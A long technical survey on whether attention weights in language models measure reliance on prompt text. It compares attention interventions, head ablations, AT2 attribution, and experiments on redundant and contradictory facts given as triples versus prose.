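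Value weighting accounts for short value vectors, so you don't have to decide in advance which tokens carry little content. It takes more work than summing attention weights but needs only one run of the model.

A content-free baseline question can correct for attention that a format attracts whatever the user asks. The researcher runs the prompt once with the real question and once with neutral filler of the same length, then subtracts the format's attention share in the second run from its share in the first. If the facts come before the question, causal masking keeps their keys and values identical in both runs, so the difference depends only on the question. Zhang and Zhang use irrelevant triples for a similar purpose, but they change the facts and keep the question.

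If the triple has 8 tokens and the sentence has 20, the earlier shares of 0.12 and 0.20 give the triple more attention per token. But if their shares with the filler question are 0.11 and 0.12, the real question added only 0.01 to the triple's share and 0.08 to the sentence's, so the sentence gained more per token as well as in total. This subtraction can remove too much. A model that attends to every fact in a short list, whatever the question, would show almost no difference between the two runs, even if its answer depended entirely on the list.

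None of these corrections can separate information from different sources once it has mixed within one position. If the triples come first, the sentence's positions may hold facts from the triples, but the triples' positions can't hold anything from the sentence. Some of the attention to the sentence may therefore reflect use of the triples. Testing both orders would spread this error across the two formats without removing it.

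## Changing attention directly and watching the answer

A researcher can test whether an answer depends on attention by changing the attention weights without changing the text. Jain and Wallace did this with small classifiers, and two studies from 2026 did it with language models. In one of the 2026 studies, raising attention to certain tokens had almost no benefit, while in the other, blocking some of the attention sharply reduced accuracy.

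### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya, in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether small grammatical tokens help a model use earlier text. They added a constant to the attention scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, in every layer and head. When the constant was 2, the largest they used, attention at a distance of five tokens rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and by 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The table gives the effects in percentage points. Each seed is a repeat of the experiment on a different random sample of Wikipedia text.

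| Model | Seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant gain (0.33 at best) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | About 1.6 better at 10 to 30 tokens, 0.3 worse at 40 to 90 |

The harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B may be noise. It rests on two seeds, and it was largest with the smallest constant, 0.1.

The rise in attention is also oddly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's unnormalised weight by about 7.4. In a single head with the other scores fixed, a rise of only 16 to 24 percent would require the tokens to have already held about 80 percent of the attention. The starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, equals the paper's average for all tokens five positions back, so the check may have included content words, whose attention fell. If so, attention to function words rose by more than the reported figures. Dangal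 and Shakya didn't check longer distances, and they acknowledge that attention may not have shifted there as intended.

A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't define the outcome it reports in percentage points. It describes the harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B as increased "degradation", which it formally defines only as the fall in attention relative to five tokens earlier. If that is the outcome, the experiment doesn't test the models' predictions.

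In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya did measure predictions. They inserted commas between neighboring content words, which roughly marks clause boundaries, and recorded the probability of a later word. As a control, they inserted equally many random content words at random places. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, commas lowered the probability by 0.007 and random words lowered it by 0.029, so commas only did less harm. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, commas improved the prediction. At 50 tokens, the correct word rose 3,294 places in the model's ranking of next tokens with commas and 280 with random words, though a word that can rise that far must have been ranked very low at first.

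Commas at boundaries also did better than commas at regular intervals, which suggests that their placement mattered.

Dangal and Shakya explain the contrast by noting that a new comma gives the model another position, with a vector computed from the text so far, while extra attention to an existing comma only makes later positions take more from a vector that is already there. They conclude that function words contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive.

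This fits the evidence that punctuation can store information about its sentence, but the experiments don't establish it. The constant was applied in every layer, so it also changed the existing commas' vectors from the second layer on. Random words disrupt a sentence more than commas do, which could explain much of the commas' advantage.

#### Raising attention to instructions and facts

The lack of benefit may be specific to function words. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a constant in the same way, but to instruction tokens. On 15 tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct followed instructions at least as well with the added constant as with the instruction alone. They warn that too large a constant can suppress other text the model needs.

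Increasing attention to a fact can make a model much more likely to use it. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) used prompts that give an old fact and then a new one, and edited the new fact's keys in selected heads to raise its attention scores. Qwen3-4B's score for using the new fact rose from 45.0 to 99.0, compared with 57.7 when they only put asterisks around the fact. Random edits to the keys in the same heads still reached 95.0, so learning the edits added fairly little.

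### Blocking attention from the options to the passage

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) examines why models do better on multiple-choice questions when the passage comes before the question and options. Across 21 models and four datasets, accuracy was 69.3 percent with the passage first and 54.5 percent with it last, which is about the same as with no passage. When the passage comes last, causal masking prevents the options from attending to it, but the final position, where the model picks an answer, can still attend to both the passage and the options.

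One experiment tested whether the options' access to the passage matters by putting the passage first and setting the attention scores from option tokens to passage tokens to minus infinity. Accuracy fell 26.8 points to 42.5 percent. The final position could still attend to the whole passage, but this evidently didn't make up for the options' lost access.

The average conceals a large difference between model families. These are the accuracies by family, averaged from the paper's results for each model:

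| Family | Passage first | Passage first, attention blocked | Passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (6 models) | 64.5 | 51.9 | 51.5 |
| Gemma (4 models) | 70.3 | 58.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen (11 models) | 71.5 | 31.4 | 55.7 |

(The paper's main text reports drops of 25 to 28 points for all three families, which these results contradict.)

In LLaMA and Gemma, blocking lowered accuracy to roughly its level when the passage comes last, where the options can't attend to the passage either. This is the expected result if the block removed this route and did little else. Qwen's accuracy fell much further, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the block probably disrupted something else.

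Blocking the attention sink is a plausible reason for Qwen's larger drop. LLaMA and Gemma normally put a start marker before the prompt, but Qwen doesn't, so the blocked tokens in Qwen may have included its sink. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) leaves the first token available in a similar experiment so that the model keeps working fairly normally. The drop of about 12 points in LLaMA and Gemma is therefore a better estimate of what the route contributes than the overall drop of 26.8 points.

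Ok and Lee also ran the test in reverse, copying the options' vectors from prompts with the passage first into prompts with the passage last. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points on average, which supports their explanation, but it fell by about a point in LLaMA.

### Why both results can hold

Blocking a route removes everything the model gets through it, however small the attention weight, while raising the weight only adds more of the same vector. Suppose the triple in the Gehry prompt has a weight of 0.05 and adds 0.2 to the score of "Frank", which beats the next candidate by 0.15. Blocking the triple makes "Frank" lose. Raising its weight by 20 percent adds 0.04 to a score that is already the highest, so the answer stays the same. Blocking or raising the weight of a comma that has a weight of 0.40 but adds 0.01 would make almost no difference.

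A large effect from blocking therefore shows that the model relied on something from that route, but not that the attention weight was large or that increasing it would help. The two studies also differ in that one changed attention to function words and the other changed attention to a passage containing the answer.

The same attention share can also have different effects depending on how the researcher produces it. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) raised the instructions' attention share to a target level in two ways, by adding to the scores before softmax or by rescaling the weights afterward. The two methods reached similar shares, but rescaling gave worse results, especially at high targets.

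*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) points out that when we block attention to some tokens, softmax redistributes their weight to the others. If an option gives 60 percent of its attention to the passage, blocking the passage multiplies the option's other attention weights by 2.5. Part of the change in the answer could come from that increase.

When blocking attention has no effect, the result is harder to interpret than when it has a large effect. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocks attention from the answer position to the question and notes that the question's content can still reach the answer position through later tokens that attended to the question. Other parts of the model may also compensate for the block. According to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), dormant backup components that become active after an ablation can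 distort estimates of importance.

### Controls for an intervention

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removed whole attention heads from GPT-2 small one at a time. The study's controls are just as useful for experiments that block attention to text.

**A correct implementation.** Huang found that existing code meant to switch off one head set values to zero after the layer had mixed its heads' outputs, which removed parts of many heads. Across all 144 heads, the effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The equivalent check for attention blocking is that the chosen weights are zero and that the model gives its original output when the block is off.

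The log-probability of the correct answer can register changes that accuracy misses when a model gets nearly everything right or everything wrong. GPT-2 got 99.5 percent right on a task that required copying a word and 0 percent on arithmetic. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and near 100 percent the model can become much less confident without changing its answers. Ok and Lee used accuracy, and several Qwen models were already close to guessing after the block, so further damage would hardly have shown.

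**Matched random heads and held-out data.** Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 others. The new examples matter because heads picked for large effects tend to look important on the examples used to pick them. Removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five.

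These controls showed that the five heads mattered for copying, but not that their role was specific to copying. Removing them also hurt arithmetic. The effect on copying was larger, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and the evidence for it was weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). A study of formats has the same problem if blocking the triples makes the model worse at everything.

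Neither attention study reports a matched control for its edit. Dangal and Shakya could have given the same bonus to an equal number of random tokens, and Ok and Lee could have blocked as many connections to other text.

### The blocking test for triples and prose

The closest existing experiment compares names with descriptions. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a small model that chooses among options, each with a name and a one-sentence description. They moved the names so that the correct name and the correct description belonged to different options. Then they blocked attention to either the names or the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 of 28, from the marker tokens where the model scores each option. The results are in percent:

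| Attention blocked | Choices that followed the name, after moving names | Correct answers, original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 90.3 |
| To names | 16.2 | 90.0 |
| To descriptions | 86.2 | 88.4 |

The model relied on both, but mostly on the names. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options changed the first column by less than 6 points in any group of four layers. The result also held for kinds of questions that the researchers hadn't used to select parts of the model. With the original names, blocking either source made little difference because the other was enough.

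Khan and colleagues also compared attention with the effects of their interventions. Blocking attention to names had a larger effect in groups of layers with more of that attention (a rank correlation of 0.73), although the groups overlapped. For single heads, attention to names was unrelated to the effect of removing the head (0.01). Removing a head also removes everything else it does, so this comparison is less direct. The questions were synthetic, and Laya's tokens can attend in both directions, so the numbers may not apply to ordinary language models.

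For prompt formats, the experimenter would put the same fact in one prompt as a triple and as a sentence of equal length, with an unrelated sentence of that length as a control. Each format would come first in half of the prompts. The experimenter would then run each prompt with attention blocked to the triple, to the sentence or to the control, but never to the first token. The effect of a segment $S$ is again the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer $Y$, now measured against the run with the control $U$ blocked:

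$$R_S=\log p(Y\mid U\text{ blocked})-\log p(Y\mid S\text{ blocked})$$

If neither blocking the triple alone nor blocking the sentence alone has an effect, the experimenter should block both together. If the model still answers correctly, the architect's name was probably already stored in its parameters.

The experimenter also has to choose which positions to block from attending to the segment. Blocking attention from all later positions in every layer is close to removing the segment from the prompt, except that the other tokens keep their positions. Blocking attention only from the final colon measures what the model reads directly from the segment at that point. This is the fairer comparison for attention shares measured at the colon, but it can underestimate reliance if the later segment's tokens already contain the fact, copied from the earlier segment.

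*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocks attention from the final position to whole prompt regions, five layers at a time, and warns that the effect depends on the prompt and the layers chosen. A format study that blocks only some layers should therefore choose them on one set of questions and test them on another. The study also divides the change in log-probability by the size of the original log-probability. This makes the same change look larger in a more confident model, a problem that using the plain difference avoids.

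Reducing attention partway would test whether equal amounts of attention have equal influence. If the triple has a share of 0.12 in one head and the sentence has 0.20, subtracting 0.76 from the triple's attention scores or 0.43 from the sentence's would lower that segment's share by 0.06. In a whole model, the experimenter would have to adjust these constants until the measured drops in share matched. If the answer's probability then falls much more for the sentence than for the triple, the same amount of attention has more influence when it goes to the sentence, and comparing the two shares would understate how much the model relies on the sentence.

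## Learning which attention heads predict the effect of removing text

Blocking attention to a segment measures reliance directly but takes extra runs of the model for every question. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked whether attention weights could replace most of those runs if a researcher first learned which heads predict the effect of removing text. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), gives each attention head a coefficient and fits the coefficients to the measured effects of hiding text. The results are the best evidence so far that attention contains usable information about reliance. They are also evidence against using simple averages, as format studies do, because those averages predicted the effects poorly in some models.

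### How AT2 works

AT2 grew out of a slower method, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which explains one answer at a time. It splits the supplied text into sources, usually sentences. In each run, it removes each source with a probability of one half, runs the language model on what is left, and records the probability of the original answer. After at least 32 runs, it fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which sources were present. Each source's coefficient is its attribution score.

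They fit the logit of the probability, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which are not valid probabilities. They also use a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the text's 98 sentences accounted for most of the effect, so 32 runs were enough.

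ContextCite needs those runs again for each new answer. AT2 does them once, on a set of training prompts:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record each head's attention share for every source, averaged over the tokens of the answer.
2. Hide each source with a probability of one half, by masking attention to it in all layers and heads, and record the new probability of the same answer. Repeat this 32 times.
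3. Compute a score for each source from the attention shares and the current coefficients. For each of the 32 runs, add up the scores of the sources that stayed visible.
4. Adjust the coefficients, which are the same for all prompts, until these totals correlate as closely as possible with the logits of the recorded probabilities.

In symbols, the score of a source $S$ is

$$\tau_S=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{lh}\,\bar A_S^{(l,h)},\qquad \bar A_S^{(l,h)}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i\in Y}A_S^{(l,h)}(i)$$

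where $\theta_{lh}$ is the coefficient of head $h$ in layer $l$ and $Y$ is the set of positions that generate the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means 1,024 coefficients. Training used 2,000 prompts with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new answer afterward takes less than half the time of a single run, even when FlashAttention hasn't stored the weights and the program must recompute them.

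Suppose a model has only two heads. The first gives the triple in the Gehry prompt a share of 0.10 and the sentence 0.50, while the second gives the triple 0.60 and the sentence 0.10. On average, the triple gets more attention (0.35 against 0.30). If the ablations yield coefficients of 3 for the first head and 0.5 for the second, the triple scores 0.60 and the sentence 1.55.

The measures in format studies are special cases of this formula. Setting all coefficients equal gives the average over all heads and layers, which is where AT2's training starts. Setting them equal in the last layer and to zero elsewhere gives the average that Zhang and Zhang report in their main analysis. Training could end at either average if that average best predicted the effects of the ablations.

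AT2's scores have no natural unit. Training optimizes for correlation within each prompt, which would stay the same if all the coefficients were multiplied by ten. A score of 1.55 therefore doesn't mean that log-probability falls by 1.55, and a score of 3 on another question doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies about twice as much on the text.

### Two ways to grade attribution scores

Both papers evaluate a method in two ways. The top-k drop is how far the log-probability of the original answer falls when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are removed. A larger drop means the method found more important sources.

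To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the experimenter removes random sets of sources and takes the rank correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the answer's actual probability. Other researchers had introduced the LDS to study the influence of training examples.

Suppose a prompt has three sources, A, B and C, and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90. A method scores the sources 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

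| Sources kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Removing A, the top source, lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, so the top-1 drop is 1.10. The LDS is 0.8, because the two columns have the same order except in the last two rows. A method that swapped the scores of A and B would have a top-1 drop of 0.12 and an LDS of 0.4.

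A method that gave all three sources the same score would still have an LDS of 0.26, because answers tend to be more probable when more of the text remains, and the sum of equal scores increases with the number of remaining sources. An LDS should therefore be compared with the LDS of equal scores rather than with zero.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) warns that both measures tend to favor methods based on leaving sources out. Leaving sources out is the right standard for reliance, which is about what happens when text is missing. But AT2 trains on almost the same quantity that the LDS measures, which gives it an advantage over averages and gradients.

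### Plain averages against learned coefficients

The *ContextCite* study included plain attention as a baseline, averaged over every head and layer and summed over each sentence. This baseline performed nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini, on the same datasets and measures. Testing it only on Llama would therefore have wrongly suggested that it also works well on Phi.

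Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 prompts from each of four datasets, three of questions and one of news articles to summarize. Averaging again did poorly with Phi. The learned coefficients beat both averaging and a gradient method on both models, and did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer with many ablations. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

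The size of the improvement is easiest to see in a later study of images. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, divide an image into regions such as objects and blocks of text, hide random regions, and fit one coefficient per head in much the same way. The table gives the LDS and the top-5 drop, averaged over five kinds of task:

| Model | Random scores | Averaged attention | Learned coefficients |
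|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.31 and 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.29 | 0.72 and 1.00 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.31 and 0.12 | 0.41 and 0.31 | 0.70 and 0.98 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0.29 and 0.14 | 0.40 and 0.31 | 0.70 and 1.02 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 0.30 and 0.15 | 0.41 and 0.35 | 0.70 and 1.00 |

Random scores have an LDS of about 0.3, probably because they are all positive and their sum grows with the number of visible regions, as in the example with equal scores. Averaged attention ranks regions only slightly better than random scores do. The learned coefficients are far better and match the strongest of the slower methods in the comparison.

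Averaging can do better in a well-chosen layer. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, average the heads of a single layer just past the middle of the model. For each token of a phrase in the answer, they keep the two document tokens with the most attention. They then remove the passage with the highest total and measure how far the log-probability of the phrase falls. These are the results for answers by Qwen2 7B on two datasets:

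| Passage removed | QuoteSum | VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Chosen by Qwen2's attention | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Chosen by Llama 2's attention | 4.60 | 2.61 |
| Chosen by Qwen2's attention, with related words | 6.17 | 3.48 |
| Passage with the largest effect | 6.41 | 4.03 |

The fourth row adds attention from other words in the same clause of the answer. When the model writes "one" in "one million dollars in 2012", it has not yet written the full amount or the year, so the attention at "one" may miss the relevant passage. Adding these words brings the choice close to the best possible one. This is a reason to be careful with measurements from a single position, such as the final colon in Dai and colleagues' study.

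The third row is more worrying for anyone studying reliance, because Llama 2's attention predicted which passage mattered to Qwen2 slightly better than Qwen2's own attention did. Llama 2's attention was also the better predictor for Llama 2's own answers on QuoteSum (5.96 against 5.53), so using the attention of the model that wrote the answer has no general advantage.

This is probably because the phrases mostly come word for word from one passage. Every model needs that passage, so any measure that finds it will do well. Attention could pass this test by locating relevant text, without showing how a particular model uses it. In the Gehry prompt, both the triple and the sentence contain "Frank Gehry", so finding the answer's words wouldn't show which of the two the model relies on.

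### Which heads carry the signal

Earlier work on retrieval heads, which copy information directly from the prompt, partly inspired Cohen-Wang and colleagues. If a few such heads do most of the copying, that would explain why learned coefficients do better than a plain average.

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) independently compares three ways of combining attention from different heads to find the documents that support an answer. The first weights all heads equally, the second averages only the heads that best picked out relevant documents in 150 training examples, and the third is AT2. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, the second method keeps 16 heads, which is fewer than 2 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

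The selected heads and AT2 did better than weighting all heads equally in almost every combination of six models and several tasks. Buchmann and Gurevych attribute this to training on the same datasets. That can't be the whole explanation, because both methods also did well on scientific articles and government reports when their heads and coefficients were learned from other data.

Unlike an ablation, the study's test counts a document as correct if it supports the answer, whether or not the model used it. An encyclopedia entry that names the architect of Gehry Tower would count even if the model remembered the name from its training data. The study therefore shows that selected heads are better at finding relevant documents, but a claim about reliance also requires evidence that the model used those documents.

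Luo and colleagues also train the heads they found useful instead of using their attention as it is. Their system, AttnComp, runs the first 13 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and passes the result to one attention layer with 16 heads. With this layer trained, AttnComp cut the retrieved text to about a seventeenth of its length, and average accuracy was 1.9 points higher than with the full text. The training labels again describe relevance. To create them, the researchers kept documents that the untrained system selected repeatedly, provided a model could answer correctly from them.

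AT2's coefficients support the idea that a few heads matter most, but only for some models. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, they are spread more evenly across layers. This may be why plain averaging works better for Llama than for Phi. However, the coefficients are an imperfect guide to which heads matter, because when several heads attend to the same text, a linear fit can divide the credit among them in many ways with almost the same result.

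### Removing the passages that score low

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 by using it to shorten prompts. Each HotpotQA question needs facts from two passages, and the prompt also contains several that don't help. They scored how much each passage contributed to the model's first answer, kept the highest-scoring passages, and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers. It worked better than choosing passages by averaged attention or by fitting a linear model to 32 ablations of each prompt.

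It seems odd that AT2 beats the kind of ablation it learns to predict. Part of the reason may be that AT2 trained on other HotpotQA questions, while the linear model had only 32 runs to learn from. AT2 may also benefit from differing from ablation, because when the first answer is wrong, ablation identifies the passages that led to it, and keeping those tends to preserve the mistake.

Attention is less closely tied to the word the model outputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog", which would probably attend to text relevant to both words, whichever it outputs. They list this as a weakness of AT2, and it is one when the goal is to measure reliance. But it may help when AT2 is used to shorten a prompt, by keeping a passage that supports the right answer even though the model first gave a different one. The improvement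 on HotpotQA is therefore better evidence that AT2 finds useful passages than that it measures reliance.

### The part played by ablation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that attention can represent the effects of removing text if one learns how much to trust each head. Their results support this, but the information about which heads to trust came from 64,000 ablations. A user could not have told from the attention weights of Phi-3.5-mini alone that their average was misleading. AT2's results are also consistent with the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found in 2019, since those came from a single attention layer and AT2 can draw on about a thousand heads.

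A second limitation is that AT2 predicts the effect of removing several sources by adding up their separate effects. This is often good enough. ContextCite, which also adds effects, has an LDS of 0.83 and 0.89 on two question datasets with Llama 3 8B, according to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. But adding effects fails when sources depend on each other.

Suppose the question is where the architect of Gehry Tower was born. The prompt has one triple that names the architect and another that gives Frank Gehry's place of birth. The model gives "Toronto" a probability of 0.90 with both triples and 0.05 if either is missing. Removing one triple lowers the logit by 5.1, but a linear fit to random ablations would put the effect at only 2.6. In half of the runs, the other triple is already missing, and removing the first one then changes nothing. (Facts stated twice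 also break the assumption, but in a different way.)

Attention may also understate the role of earlier triples in such chains. When the model writes "Toronto", its heads are likely to attend to the triple that contains the word. The triple that names the architect may have influenced the answer earlier, by changing the vectors at later positions. Buchmann and Gurevych found this pattern in questions that require several documents, where attention-based methods were best at finding the document that contains the answer and got worse for documents earlier in the chain.

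They also found that attention predicted the effect of removing text less well when the model had written out its reasoning before answering, unless they masked the reasoning. A model that has already written "the architect was Frank Gehry" can copy the name from its own text, so its final answer may attend little to the triple or sentence that the name came from. A study of formats in current models that reason at length would have to trace both the reasoning and the answer back to the prompt.

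### Consequences for last-layer averages

None of these experiments tests an average over the heads of the last layer, so how well it would predict the effect of ablation is unknown. There is little reason to expect it to do well, because the large coefficients were not mainly in the last layer in any of the three models. In Phi-3.5-mini, most of them were in the middle layers.

The good result for Llama-3-8B came from an average over all layers, so it doesn't support Zhang and Zhang's last-layer figures for the same model. Neither average has been compared with ablation for Mistral-7B or Vicuna in this work, and the difference between Llama and Phi shows that success with one model doesn't guarantee success with another. The minimum check before interpreting the last-layer average would be to compute its LDS on a few hundred prompts.

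### Training AT2 on triples and prose

The AT2 software comes with coefficients for several popular models, according to the *AT2* page on PyPI, a public library of Python software. These coefficients would be a poor starting point for comparing formats unless someone first checked them on triples, because the general training set consists of ordinary instructions with supporting text, which is presumably mostly prose.

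Coefficients transferred well between text datasets but less well between kinds of images. When Kang and colleagues trained on one kind of task and tested on another, the LDS averaged 0.59, compared with 0.72 when both were the same kind. Training on a mixture of all five kinds raised it back to 0.72. Triples and prose may differ as much as diagrams and scanned documents do, so the training prompts should include both triples and prose.

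A suitable training set would have about 2,000 prompts, each with perhaps ten triples and ten sentences. The needed fact would be in a triple in half of the prompts and in a sentence in the other half, with the order varied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 by hiding single tokens, but hiding whole triples and sentences would be better here, because hiding the word "architect" leaves a triple that no longer states a fact. Both attention shares, which AT2 uses, and attention per token, which Kang and colleagues use, would be worth trying.

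Even with a high LDS on new questions, the scores could be too high for all triples while still ranking triples correctly against each other and sentences correctly against each other. To detect this, the researcher would compare the measured effects of removing triples and sentences that have equal scores in the same prompts. If removing the triples has less effect, attention overstates the model's reliance on triples even after training.

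Fitting the coefficients on triples alone and then on prose alone would help explain such a bias. If the coefficients fitted on prose predict poorly for triples, the same attention from the same heads has different consequences in the two formats. Ding and colleagues' results suggest repeating the procedure with a different model's attention as another control. If that model's attention predicts the effects of the ablations equally well, the scores probably reflect which text is relevant rather than how the original model uses it.

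For many format studies, training AT2 would take more model runs than it saves. Measuring reliance on two segments by removing each one takes two extra runs per question, so the 64,000 runs needed for training would cover 32,000 questions. Dai and colleagues' three Wikidata datasets had 4,064 questions in total. If each prompt contains 40 separate triples and sentences, removing them one at a time takes 40 runs per question, and AT2 starts to save runs after about 1,600 questions.

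## Redundant and contradictory facts in two formats

Ablation works badly when a prompt states the same fact as triples and as prose. Removing either version may change almost nothing, even though the model needs one of them.

### A fact stated twice

Suppose the probability that a model names the right architect depends on the prompt as follows:

| Prompt contains | Probability of "Frank Gehry" |
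|---|---|
| Triples and prose | 0.95 |
| Triples only | 0.90 |
| Prose only | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Removing the triples from the full prompt lowers the score by 0.03, and removing the prose lowers it by 0.05. These drops add up to 0.08, but removing both formats lowers the score by 0.75. The difference of 0.67 is a simple measure of redundancy. It would be zero if the two formats contributed separately, and negative if the model needed both at once. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses a similar quantity to tell whether search systems duplicate or complement each other.

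The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages the cost of removing a segment over both orders of removal. The triples cost 0.03 if they go first and 0.70 if the prose has already gone. With $T$ for triples and $P$ for prose:

$$\phi_T=\tfrac12\big[p(T,P)-p(P)\big]+\tfrac12\big[p(T)-p(\varnothing)\big]=\tfrac12(0.03+0.70)=0.365$$

The same calculation gives the prose ½(0.05 + 0.72) = 0.385, and the two values add up to the full 0.75.

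Shapley values divide the credit fairly, but they don't help much in comparing formats. With two segments, the difference between their Shapley values always equals the difference between the probabilities for the two single-format prompts, here 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02. They also don't show which copy the model read. A model that used the triples only when the prose was missing could produce almost the same probabilities, with 0.92 instead of 0.95 for the full prompt.

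Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often redundancy makes ablation results misleading in long documents, where a sentence often repeats a number from a chart. They gave four models six pages with at least two copies of the needed fact. Masking only the copy that the dataset lists as evidence left 76 to 94 percent of the correct answers intact, while masking every copy they had found left 20 to 53 percent. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, but the gap was at least 40 points for all four.

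They also ran ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random ablations. A passage with a copy elsewhere scored about a third as high as a passage without one, and all the copies together scored about as high as the passage without a copy. AT2 learns from the same kind of ablation, so it may well split credit among copies too. As Yuan and colleagues point out, masking one copy tests whether that copy is necessary and masking them all tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but neither shows which copy the model used.

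### The contradiction test

If the two copies disagree, the answer shows which one the model followed. A single prompt isn't enough, though. When the triple names Frank Gehry and the sentence names Renzo Piano, a model that answers "Frank Gehry" may prefer triples, prefer whichever source comes first, or remember the building from its training. The experimenter therefore swaps both the names and the order. The table shows what four kinds of model would answer:

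| Prompt | Follows triples | Follows prose | Follows the later source | Follows memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple (Gehry), then sentence (Piano) | Gehry | Piano | Piano | Gehry |
| Sentence (Piano), then triple (Gehry) | Gehry | Piano | Gehry | Gehry |
| Triple (Piano), then sentence (Gehry) | Piano | Gehry | Gehry | Gehry |
| Sentence (Gehry), then triple (Piano) | Piano | Gehry | Piano | Gehry |

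Real models mix these patterns, so the experimenter has to count answers over many questions. Using two wrong names, such as Renzo Piano and Zaha Hadid, makes answers from memory easier to spot, because "Frank Gehry" is then unlikely to have come from the prompt.

The two sides should also mention their answers equally often. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which tested 13 models, found that repeating a claim from a low-credibility source can make models switch to that claim. *GraphEcho* (2026) isolates this effect by giving a model two opposing pieces of evidence and then adding four more representations of one of them. The additions contain no new evidence, so any shift toward that side comes from repetition. Triples repeat names more than prose does, so if a model favors the triples, repetition could be part of the reason.

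### Which format wins

Liu and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in *Format as a Prior*. They took 4,000 factual claims, each with three false counterclaims and a supporting text for every claim. GPT-4o-mini converted the texts into triples, tables or infoboxes (the boxes of labeled facts in Wikipedia articles). The researchers randomized the order and dropped any question that the model under test answered correctly even once in 16 attempts without evidence. They assigned formats at random instead of swapping them within each pair of claims, but random assignment should have much the same effect over about 1,900 prompts per comparison.

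This table counts only answers that followed one format and not the other, and gives the share that followed the first. The averages cover ten models and are calculated from the paper's raw counts.

| Comparison | Average (percent) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples against prose | 51 | 43 (GLM-4 9B) | 61 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Triples against tables | 72 | 50 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 85 (Qwen3-32B) |
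| Triples against infoboxes | 75 | 56 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 86 (Qwen3-30B) |
| Prose against tables | 73 | 66 (Gemma-2-27B) | 76 (Mistral-7B) |
| Prose against infoboxes | 71 | 64 (Gemma-2-27B) | 83 (Mistral-7B) |
| Infoboxes against tables | 54 | 37 (Mistral-7B) | 63 (Llama-3.1-8B) |

Triples and prose both clearly beat tables and infoboxes, but neither beat the other overall. All four Qwen3 models leaned toward triples, while Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o-mini leaned toward prose.

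The two-to-one preference for prose comes from a separate comparison, in which both sides were supposed to contain the same facts and triples won only 34 percent of the time. The number of triples seems to matter a lot. When Liu and colleagues extracted exactly 4, 8 or 12 triples from a text and compared them with prose, the triples won 33, 41 and 47 percent of the time. The 34 percent in the matched comparison is so close to the four-triple result that one would want to check whether the prose contained extra facts.

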